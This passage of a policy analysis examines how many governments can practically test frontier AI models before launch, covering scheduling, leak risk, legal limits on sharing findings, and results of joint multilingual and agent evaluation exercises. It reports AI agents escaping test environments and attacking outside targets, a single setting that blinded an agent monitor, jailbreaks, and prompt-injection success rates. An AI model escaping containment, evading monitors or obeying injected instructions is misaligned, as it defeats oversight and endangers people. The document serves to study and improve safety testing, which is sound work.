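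A useful test window has to cover the first test, the repair and a second test. OpenAI said it had dealt with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final configuration. UK AISI could not properly check this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only the company's word that the repair worked.

### Fitting ten testers in before one launch

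Suppose that N testers each need d working days and that the developer can support k of them at a time. The total number of working days is

D = d × ⌈N/k⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of rounds. Ten testers who need five days each take 50 working days one after another, and five if they all work at once. If the developer can support three at a time, there are four rounds and the total is 20 days. The fourth round has only one tester in it, so accepting the tenth government adds a whole week.

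The table also shows how many staff the developer needs at the busiest time, assuming a 40-hour week and the previous section's invented figure of 150 hours of support per tester for each model.

| Testers at a time | Rounds | Working days, 5-day tests | Working days, 20-day tests | Developer's staff in the busiest week, 5-day tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 11–12 |
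| 5 | 2 | 10 | 40 | 19 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 38 |

With one tester at a time, the developer needs only four people but has to wait ten weeks. Running all ten tests at once takes a week but requires 38 people who know the model and its safeguards to be available just before the launch. Three at a time seems the most realistic for a large company. It would take 20 working days, which would just fit into the 30 calendar days requested in the American order, but only if the other governments may test during the American review. If they have to wait until it is over, as the White House asked of Britain in September, the two periods add up to about two months.

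The second-to-last column is more discouraging. If every government insisted on the 20 days in the EU's code, ten tests would take 80 working days, or 16 weeks, even with three running at a time. Ten tests of that length are practical before a launch only if nearly all of them run at the same time.

Testing in rounds can also make the first results outdated, because the developer may change the safeguards after a second-round tester finds a flaw. The first testers then have to repeat part of their work, or their governments rely on results that may no longer hold. Simultaneous tests avoid this, but several institutes may spend their time finding the same flaw.

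### Whether government tests delay launches

So far, developers have mostly kept to their launch dates rather than wait for tests to finish. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could verify the repaired safeguards. It released Astra while UK AISI was still running experiments to find out whether the model attacked outside targets only because it believed they were simulated. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without letting UK AISI test it first.

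Governments have held up releases in other ways. At the US government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to around 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but it also had its own reasons for a gradual release. Its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* cites the model's greater abilities and the limits of benchmarks in predicting how people will use it. OpenAI might therefore not have released the model to everyone at once even without the request.

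The other case is Fable 5, which the US government restricted on 12 June, three days after release, because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity. Anthropic made the model available again worldwide on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. This interruption of nearly three weeks came after the launch and the government tests, so it was not a delay caused by testing. It suggests that a longer test could sometimes save a company time, but outside testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking the models, and more hours might not have found that flaw.

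Companies themselves have caused some of the clearest delays. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra's release because of the model's hacking ability. According to the system card, OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards until that work complied. In November 2026 the company said that its own stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. A company has some interest in presenting a delay as caution, but the statement at least shows that developers hold models back without a government telling them to.

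A launch delay can have both internal and government causes. Anthropic uses outside testers' findings in its launch decisions, so it could decide to postpone a launch after a government institute reports a flaw, and the public might never learn why. Still, the releases of 2025 and 2026 offer little support for the claim that government testing delays launches. The claim would be much more plausible if tests were compulsory and a developer had to wait for all ten results, because the number of rounds would then directly affect the launch date.

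### Testing earlier or later

Starting tests on an earlier snapshot of the model is the simplest way to gain time. This works better for measuring abilities than for testing safeguards, which may still change. Anthropic ran some of its biological tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5 with its refusals removed. It did not directly compare that version with the final model, but expected the relevant abilities to be broadly similar. A government that wants more evidence could repeat a small set of tasks on the final version and rerun the full test only if the scores have changed.

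Findings about old versions are also easier to dismiss. Trajectory Labs, a private tester, spent five days getting a model protected by Fable 5's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Anthropic pointed out that the test involved an earlier version of the safeguards. That may be a fair answer, but nobody outside the company can tell without a test of the new version.

Testers can also follow a model throughout its training. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots and considers the trend as well as the final result, and in 2025 it gave government researchers systems at several stages of development. An institute that already knows the model can use the last days before launch to look for changes. But the developer has to support the tester for months, and the longer process increases the risk that information about an unfinished product leaks. If ten governments each wanted five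 snapshots, the developer would have to support 50 tests for one model.

After release, testers have more time and can all examine the same product. UK AISI tests models before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Testing after release suits research questions and slow experiments, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. But developers cannot use the findings to strengthen safeguards before launch.

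As a compromise, the developer can begin with a limited release, giving the finished model to a small group of customers while testing continues, as OpenAI did with the safeguards of GPT-5.6. This gives testers more time with the finished model and exposes fewer people to any flaw they find. One or two governments could test before the limited release and the others during it, so the developer would have fewer testers to support at once. The arrangement helps only if the developer is willing to postpone the wider release when a tester finds a serious flaw.

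Even a thorough test before launch goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They propose combining periodic deep assessments with automatic monitoring and new reviews after major changes or incidents. For example, on 29 September, 26 days after it published Astra's system card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A government that had tested Astra as a chatbot in August would have had good reason to test it again.

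## Confidentiality as more governments gain access

A developer that lets ten governments test a model has to trust ten organisations with an unreleased product. Each gets accounts, documents and often a version of the model without its usual refusals, and any of them could leak this material or have it stolen. The governments also take a risk, because a secret test question loses its value once the developer has seen it, and some of their findings may be state secrets.

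### What can leak

The harm from a leak depends mostly on what information gets out. The table shows the lowest access level, from black-box (1) to white-box (3), at which a tester could normally leak each kind.

| What could leak | Lowest access level | Who would suffer most |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 3 (an imitation is possible from 1) | The developer and the public |
| Design details | 2 | The developer |
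| How the safeguards fail | 1 | The public, then the developer |
| Unreleased product plans | Any, even before the test starts | The developer |
| A government's secret test questions | Any, if the test runs on the developer's servers | The institute and everyone who relies on its results |
| Classified findings | 1, if the tester has secret knowledge | The government that classified them |

A leak of the model's weights would harm a developer most, because nobody can take them back and whoever has them can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Few testers need their own copy, but weights have leaked after a company shared them with outsiders. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert recount in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access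 to Frontier AI* (2026). Testers without the weights could still collect enough of a model's answers to train an imitation, a method called distillation. OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this through OpenAI's ordinary customer interface. A tester's account would make distillation even easier, because it would have generous limits and no automatic bans.

Design details can leak through documents about training, through the probabilities that reveal a model's size, and through evaluators themselves. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. An institute that tests five developers faces this risk.

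In the short term, the most dangerous leak is probably information about how safeguards fail. A tester who defeats a safeguard has a working method of attack, which may be short enough to fit in an email. The developer can limit the harm by fixing the flaw, so an old jailbreak is much less useful to a criminal than a new one, while stolen weights stay useful for longer.

An institute can learn about a developer's product plans without access to the model, because a developer that books a test for March reveals that a new model is coming. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that journalists learned the model existed from a database that Anthropic had left open to the public. Developers may worry most about governments that also support a domestic competitor.

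A government's test questions can leak to the developer. If ten institutes share one set of questions, a leak at any of them spoils the test for all ten. Leaked questions about biological weapons might also show an attacker which steps officials consider hardest.

Classified findings are unusual because the secret may come from the tester rather than the model. A model's answer about a nuclear weapon might be a guess, and only someone with access to government secrets can tell whether it is correct. That confirmation is itself secret, so the developer's staff may not be allowed to read it.

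### The RUSI study of outside access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote their study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, which published it in May 2026. Google supported the project. The study draws on three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, and on individual consultations. The 39 experts who took part included evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts.

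The study covers private evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It explicitly excludes government regulators and law enforcement. Its findings therefore apply to government testers only by analogy, although an attacker could use a government tester's stolen password in the same way.

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories:

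- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the company built it
- manipulation of the model itself, for example by inserting a hidden backdoor
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- theft of a tester's credentials
- access that stays open after the test has ended

The study then rates how much each type of access contributes to each danger. Permission to change the model's internals is rated the riskiest overall, because someone who has it could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Simple questioning and access to evaluation results rate among the lowest overall, but questioning is a main route to bypassing safeguards, and evaluation results carry a high risk of accidental exposure. Stolen credentials and lingering access make most of the other dangers worse, so the study recommends controlling both in every test.

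In these ratings, "high" means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, not that it is likely. Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion, and call them indicative. Many of their examples, such as the 2025 theft of access tokens from a sales chatbot, did not involve third-party testing. A developer preparing to admit a new tester can use the study as a checklist, but not to estimate how likely a leak is.

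The study recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers first agree on common terms for levels of access. They should then work with cybersecurity specialists to write shared standards for granting, securing, monitoring and revoking access, including agreed procedures for incidents. Finally, they should collect data on what goes wrong and use it to correct the ratings. The study also recommends making rules compatible across countries, so that evaluators who work in several of them do not face contradictory requirements.

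The last part matters most to the question of how many governments should test, because nobody has published the figures needed to answer it. Agreement on the first part also doesn't seem close. Evaluators, developers and policy specialists met at a RUSI event in Brussels in May, and RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that there was still no shared working definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards.

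### How the risk grows with each tester

Suppose that each tester has a 1% chance of leaking something about each model it tests. This figure is invented. If the risks are equal and independent, the chance that at least one of n testers leaks is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance for one tester. Two testers give a risk of about 2% and ten give about 9.6%. For a developer with six models a year, ten testers run 60 tests, and the chance of at least one leak during the year rises to 45%. With two testers it would be 11%.

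Real testers vary in how careful they are. An institute with a long history of handling secrets, vetted staff and its own secure computers should be much less likely to leak than one founded last year that rents its computers and relies on contractors. The table shows what happens if nine testers each have a 0.1% risk of leaking and the tenth has a 5% risk.

| Testers | Calculation | Chance of at least one leak per model |
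|---|---|---|
| Two at 1% | 1 − 0.99² | 2.0% |
| Ten at 1% | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ | 9.6% |
| Nine at 0.1% and one at 5% | 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.95 | 5.9% |
| The same ten, after the nine careful testers halve their risk | 1 − 0.9995⁹ × 0.95 | 5.4% |
| The same ten, after the weak tester halves its risk | 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.975 | 3.4% |
| The nine careful testers alone | 1 − 0.999⁹ | 0.9% |

The tester with the weakest security accounts for most of the risk to confidentiality, so improving its security helps far more than improving everyone else's. Nine careful testers together are safer than two average ones. Which governments have access therefore matters more to a developer than how many do.

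The risks are not independent either. If all ten institutes used the same cloud provider and it was the only weak point, they would tend to leak together. The chance of at least one leak would then be closer to 1% than to 9.6%, but that leak could expose everything all ten held.

One leak can also make the next more likely, as happened with Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. On the day Anthropic announced the model, a few members of a private online chat group reportedly gained access to it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The Next Web reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's environment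 or affected Anthropic's core systems.

No government tester was involved, and the group gained use of the model but not its weights. But the case shows that the party with the weakest security may not be on the list of approved organisations. It could be a contractor working for an institute or for the developer. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies had probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". A few dozen government testers add little risk when thousands of people already have access. They add more before the announcement, when fewer outsiders have the model, especially if they have the version without safeguards.

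The formula also treats all leaks as equally harmful. Even if a developer cannot make a leak less likely, it can reduce the harm by giving a tester it trusts less only level 1 access. That tester could still leak a jailbreak or a launch date, but not the model's weights. A government that only reads another government's report has even less to leak, although the report may describe flaws that the developer has not yet fixed.

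### Security controls and their limits

Hurel and colleagues assign the technical controls to the developer and nearly all the procedural and contractual controls to both sides. If ten institutes tested a model, the developer would therefore have to agree on most of these shared controls with each institute separately and check that each was following them.

**Least-privilege accounts** give testers only the access their task requires and expire automatically when it ends. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen password and prevents testers from keeping access they no longer need. But testers can't always predict what access they will need. An institute that finds a strange result may want to examine a part of the system outside its permissions, and a short test may be over before the developer approves the request.

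**Logging** records who connected and what they did. It helps the developer notice a stolen account or a tester who is systematically collecting answers to train an imitation model. It usually detects a leak only after it has begun. It also conflicts with the secrecy of the government's questions, because a complete log contains all of them. The two sides could record only the time and volume of requests, or give the full log to somebody they both trust, but either option would make misuse harder for the developer to spot.

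**On-site rooms** keep sensitive material inside the company's building. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for testing in which independent evaluators work at the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. They argue that this can be safer than deep access over the internet, where a weakness in the evaluator's network might let an attacker steal weights or insert a backdoor. The evaluators would use the company's devices, work in secure rooms under supervision and take away only what the developer had screened.

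Two early trials suggest that such visits are practical on a small scale. In March 2026, one person from METR, a private evaluation organisation, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could make the monitoring miss an agent's activity, which it probably would not have noticed without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident, but they could not question the model involved. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees.

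Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that visitors may also accidentally overhear conversations or see systems outside the scope of their work. Searching visitors' bags doesn't stop them from remembering what they learned. The paper therefore suggests vetting evaluators and temporarily barring them from joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners already face a one-year ban on taking paid work from banks they have supervised. The paper also warns that too much control by the developer, for instance over evaluators' notes, could make the results less credible.

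On-site work is also difficult for governments because an institute can hardly type secret questions into a laptop that the company owns and monitors, and a company's meeting room is unlikely to be approved for classified work. Ten national teams would also need ten sets of supervised desks in the same weeks before a launch. On-site work therefore suits one or two institutes that need level 3 access much better than ten that mostly want to ask the model questions.

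**Secure enclaves** could, in principle, protect both sides. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing its data. The developer would put in the model, the institute would put in its questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. When they wrote in January 2026, enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time. An enclave also protects the questions and the weights only while the test runs, so if the result is a working jailbreak, someone still has to keep it secret afterwards.

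**Deletion of test data** reduces the amount of data either side can lose later. The developer agrees not to keep the questions, and the institute destroys the model's answers once it has finished its report. Neither can easily prove that no copies remain. Deletion also removes the evidence a second government would need to check the result. A compromise would be to keep one encrypted copy for a fixed period, with the developer and the institute each holding half of the key.

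Non-disclosure agreements make people more careful by setting penalties for leaks, but they do not stop hackers. They are also harder to enforce against a foreign government than against a private firm, and compensation would not undo a leak of the model's weights.

All these controls mainly target people. But in 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and reached outside systems, so an institute must also make sure the model itself cannot leak information.

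### Why governments cannot always share

If each additional tester adds a risk, it seems natural for one government to test a model and share its results with the others, but four kinds of legal obstacle can prevent this, even between close allies.

The first is the **duty to protect trade secrets**. An institute usually receives a company's information under an agreement that limits who may see it, and giving it to another government without permission could break that agreement. In the US, it may also be a crime, because the Trade Secrets Act punishes federal employees who disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under an arrangement that protects it adequately. UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so it is unclear whether Article 78 covers them.

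**Freedom-of-information laws** let citizens request documents that public bodies hold. Most protect commercial secrets to some extent, but the exceptions vary. In Britain, officials can withhold information that would harm a company's commercial interests only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A report shared with nine other governments is therefore subject to nine more sets of rules, each interpreted by different officials and courts.

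Courts can force disclosure too. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite the case of Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They recommend that evaluators promise to warn the developer of any such demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. Governments could include the same promise in their agreements with each other. This would give the developer time to object, though the objection might fail.

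**Classification** restricts findings to people with the right security clearance. Four of the Network's ten members (the US, the UK, Canada and Australia) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and have long-established channels for exchanging secrets. The others depend on separate agreements, which may not cover such findings. The reason for a test may also be secret. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the US order of June 2026 uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government wants to see before release. A foreign government would not necessarily know why the US had chosen one model over another.

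The US can also restrict access to the model itself. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June was an export control directive that required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. As written, it also covered UK AISI's British staff. The University of Surrey describes the measure as a licence requirement and says Anthropic disabled both models because it could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice.

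Washington can achieve much the same with a request. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from UK AISI because it wanted to make sure first that US systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It has since reversed that decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

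The last obstacle is a **regulator's duty to act on what it learns**. If UK AISI learns of a problem with a model, it can help the developer fix it without taking further action. The European Commission has some discretion over which cases to pursue, but as the enforcer of the AI Act it could hardly ignore a British report that a company had broken the rules. A developer that had cooperated voluntarily with UK AISI might then face a Commission investigation and a fine. RUSI's commentary says that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. They would have the same reason to object if the Office got the information from an institute that isn't a regulator, and they could respond by telling that institute less.

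A British promise never to pass anything to Brussels would protect the relationship with developers, but it could leave a regulator unaware of a serious danger. A better agreement would probably let the institute share urgent threats to public safety immediately, and ordinary findings only after the developer has had time to fix them. The regulator could agree not to fine a developer solely on the basis of ordinary findings, but could still investigate for itself.

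Well before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered in *Looking Ahead* how the AI Office and UK AISI could divide their work. They suggest that the two bodies test models already on the market together, but work separately on tests that need sensitive information or deep access. They reason that sharing secrets with more people than necessary gives attackers more places to look. This division is sensible for security, but it leaves most of the developer's burden in place because each government would still run its own tests before launch.

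Developers own much of the confidential material, so they can remove part of the problem themselves. A developer's agreement with one institute could name the other governments allowed to receive the institute's results, or the developer could send them the report itself. Thurnherr and colleagues also see room for cooperation on the less sensitive parts of a test when other parts must remain secret. An institute could write a full report for the developer and a shorter one for foreign partners, telling the partners that a safeguard had failed, how much work the attack took and whether the repair held, but not how the attack worked. The shorter report would be much safer to send to nine governments, but they would have to take most of it on trust because they could not check the result without access of their own.

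## When a repeated test adds evidence, and what joint exercises have shown

Every additional tester takes up the developer's time and adds some risk of a leak. Whether adding one is worthwhile depends on what the new tester can find that the others have not.

### Repetition, replication and new coverage

Once one institute has tested how well a model attacks a simulated company network, a second institute's test of the same model is redundant if it uses the same tasks, software and settings. The second score may differ a little by chance, but the first institute could have reduced that variation by running more attempts on the accounts it already had.

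In a replication, another institute tries to answer the same question but chooses its own methods. For instance, it writes its own prompts and code, and its own staff read the records of what the model did. If the results agree, the original finding is less likely to come from a software bug or weak elicitation. If they disagree, at least one of the institutes needs to explain its result.

A new test can also cover a risk, language or method that nobody has tried yet. Its results need not agree with earlier ones, because they measure different things. The country matters as well as the language because, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the same answer from a model can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on local rules, infrastructure and how attackers behave.

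Governments may have other reasons to repeat a test, such as training their own staff. That is a reasonable aim, but staff can train on a model already on the market without affecting the developer's launch.

According to AISI's summary, the French institute INESIA advises testers with limited resources to first establish which decision their work will inform and what results would change the next step. This rule also works well for deciding whether to repeat a test. If no plausible result would change what the developer or any government does, the repeat can wait until after the launch.

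### How much a second tester catches

Suppose that a model has a dangerous ability and that each tester has a 30% chance of missing it. This figure and the others in the next few paragraphs are invented. If two testers' errors are independent, the chance that both miss the ability is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

But testers who work in similar ways tend to miss the same things. If p is the chance that one tester misses the ability, and ρ is the correlation between the two testers' errors, then

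P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 0.3 and ρ at 0.5, the chance that both testers miss is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. The second tester reduces the risk of a miss by 21 percentage points if its errors are independent of the first tester's, but by only 10.5 points if they correlate at 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the second test is fully redundant.

With more than two testers, the chance that all of them miss the ability depends on why their errors correlate. A simple assumption is that half the time all the testers succeed or fail together because of something they share, and otherwise they err independently. The errors of any two testers then have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance that all n testers miss the ability is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3ⁿ.

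| Testers | All miss, independent errors | All miss, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| 10 | Below 0.001% | 15.0% |

On these assumptions, ten testers who share a weakness are more likely to miss the ability than two independent testers. The last five of the ten add almost nothing to the chance of finding it, although the developer would have to support each of them.

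Government testers can share a weakness in many ways. They may use the same public benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the same software and the same automated grader. The developer may also give them all the same safeguards-reduced model, and if its training has damaged the ability they are looking for, none of them will find it. A developer or government that wants more evidence from a second tester should therefore choose one that works differently.

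### False alarms

More testers also raise more false alarms. If each of ten independent testers has a 5% chance of reporting a danger that does not exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With two testers, it is just under 10%. The developer has to investigate each report, probably in the weeks before a launch.

How seriously to take an alarm depends on how common the dangerous ability is. Suppose one model in ten has it. When a single tester raises an alarm, the model has the ability 61% of the time. If a second independent tester finds the same thing, the figure rises to 96%. But if ten institutes test the model and officials know only that at least one raised an alarm, the figure is only 22%.

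Governments could require alarms from two testers before they act. With ten testers, this would reduce the chance of acting on false alarms to about 9%. With only two testers, it would mean missing 51% of real dangers, because both would have to find the ability. It seems better to respond to every alarm by quickly trying to replicate that one finding than to count alarms.

Some findings hardly need even that. When an institute hands over a jailbreak, the developer can try it and see whether it works. False alarms are a bigger problem for findings that rest on a score or on somebody's judgement of what the model meant to do. The Network's joint exercises show that both can easily be wrong.

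### The pilot: three institutes, three scores

Between October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* presents the work as a trial of joint testing, not as a safety assessment. The institutes knew that the benchmarks were probably so easy that they would not distinguish between strong models. Their experts met weekly and recorded the choices they made.

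One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of maths problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Still, their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code and the model's full answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different rules for extracting the final number. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, which means that more than half of the mistakes it had first attributed to the model came from the test. The new score was close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

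This was a successful replication. Without the other two scores, Singapore would have had little reason to suspect its own.

The other disagreement, on SQuAD2.0, was not caused by a bug. SQuAD2.0 tests whether a model can answer questions about a text and recognise when the text does not contain the answer. Singapore and the UK gave the model basic instructions, while the US institute had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt.

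| Institute | Set-up | Score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| US | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

All of these scores are valid. The British one is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one to what the model can do with some effort. But the gap between them is more than 20 times the British margin of error, which covers only chance variation within one set-up. If the benchmark had measured a dangerous ability and governments had agreed to act on any model scoring above 80, this model would have passed that threshold in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean ones.

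The US institute also ran a general-knowledge benchmark in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, and the Network's members suggested that native speakers could help make the comparison fairer.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

The next exercise covered safeguards in other languages and, in a separate strand, cybersecurity. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarised it for a meeting in Paris that February. The UK led the cybersecurity strand and ran its tests, and France contributed its own benchmark.

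*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the language strand. The institutes translated more than 6,000 English prompts into nine other languages, including Japanese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them all on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts, with slightly different computing set-ups. A third model rated each answer as acceptable or not, and native speakers checked the ratings.

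On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but for privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

The difference was much larger for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, for example to make it reveal a password. These attacks succeeded against one model in 63.7% of cases in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other in 33% of cases in Japanese and 23% in English. A government that tested only in English would have seriously underestimated how vulnerable the first model was in Japanese, however many times it repeated the test. This is the best evidence from the exercises that an additional tester can add something new.

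The automated judge was less reliable than its overall scores suggest. It disagreed with people in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). Its most common error was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one French test, the model refused to reveal a secret password but added that it was "not" Delta012, which was the password, and the judge decided that the secret was safe.

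The Japanese institute counted the judge's errors on 400 questions for each model.

| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, accepted by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on what was acceptable | 90% | 95% |

The judge missed 49% of one model's unacceptable answers and 63% of the other's, considerably more than the 30% assumed earlier. An official who saw only the last row would probably still trust it. If ten governments had all used this judge, they would all have made the same mistakes, and a few hours of work by a Japanese speaker would have been more useful than the nine additional runs.

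Human graders have weaknesses too. Most languages had only a few annotators, and they could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them. Local law also affected how some answers should be graded. The Canadian annotator for Cantonese noted that a prompt meant to test copyright violations did not do so in Canada, because the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired there in 2016. A grader in a country with longer copyright terms could reasonably have marked the same answer differently.

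### Agents in nine languages

In July 2025 the Network published an exercise on AI agents, which use software tools and carry out tasks in several steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

Singapore led the fraud and leakage strand. It tested two anonymised models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

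The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. These rates were far lower than in the earlier exercise, but they do not measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed for technical reasons.

Judging agents was also harder than judging written answers. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one automated judge disagreed with human annotators in about 23% of cases on average (15–36% depending on the language), and another in about 28% (23–41%). Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators but were stricter in Mandarin, so no single correction would fix their scores in every language.

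In the hacking strand, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models, which the report calls E and F, on two sets of puzzles in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Each agent normally had ten attempts at a puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of the puzzles in Intercode but only 10.5% of those in Cybench, which contains professional-level problems. Two governments using different benchmarks could report scores for the model's "hacking ability" that differ by a factor of six without either making a mistake.

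Other settings mattered less than the institutes expected, and their effects differed between the two models. On Intercode, raising the temperature (which makes a model's output more random) from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score by about 39% but affected Model F much less. Doubling the token limit to 5 million barely helped Model E on either benchmark. UK AISI warned that more capable models might benefit more, and its 2026 finding that tests with low token limits can understate hacking ability suggests it was right. The results of even a careful replication may therefore not hold for newer models.

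Chance had a large effect on individual puzzles. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did so with 39. A tester who allowed only one attempt at each puzzle could easily get a different list of solved puzzles on a second run. The uncertainty in the overall success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The institute that already has access can therefore reduce this kind of error with a few more runs, without another government repeating the test.

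Some faults were in the puzzles. One set of instructions told the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and this caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search also found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The agents could still have solved these puzzles in other ways, but the scores may understate their ability. Every institute that uses the same puzzles will have the same faults in its tests until someone finds them by reading the records closely.

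### What testing released models leaves unknown

None of the published accounts describes a test of an unreleased model. Anyone could download the models in the pilot and in the language strand. The agent exercise included unnamed closed models, but their developers had already made statements about the languages they supported, which suggests that the models were on the market. The 2024 joint tests by the US and the UK are closer to pre-launch testing, but only two governments took part.

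The Network's exercises therefore provide little evidence about whether ten institutes could work together under a launch deadline, with confidential documents and a model that was still changing. Singapore and its partners could freely exchange code and the model's full answers. If the model had been unreleased, its developer might have objected to that exchange, and finding the error in the GSM8K score could have taken much longer.

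The exercises also cannot show how often a second government would catch a dangerous ability that another had missed. They were meant to improve the institutes' methods, and nobody knew in advance which dangerous abilities the models had. A future exercise could hide a known ability in a model, give the model to several institutes without telling them what to look for, and count how many find it. That would measure the miss rate and the correlation between the institutes' misses, the two numbers that matter most in deciding how many testers are enough.

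### Who ran the models

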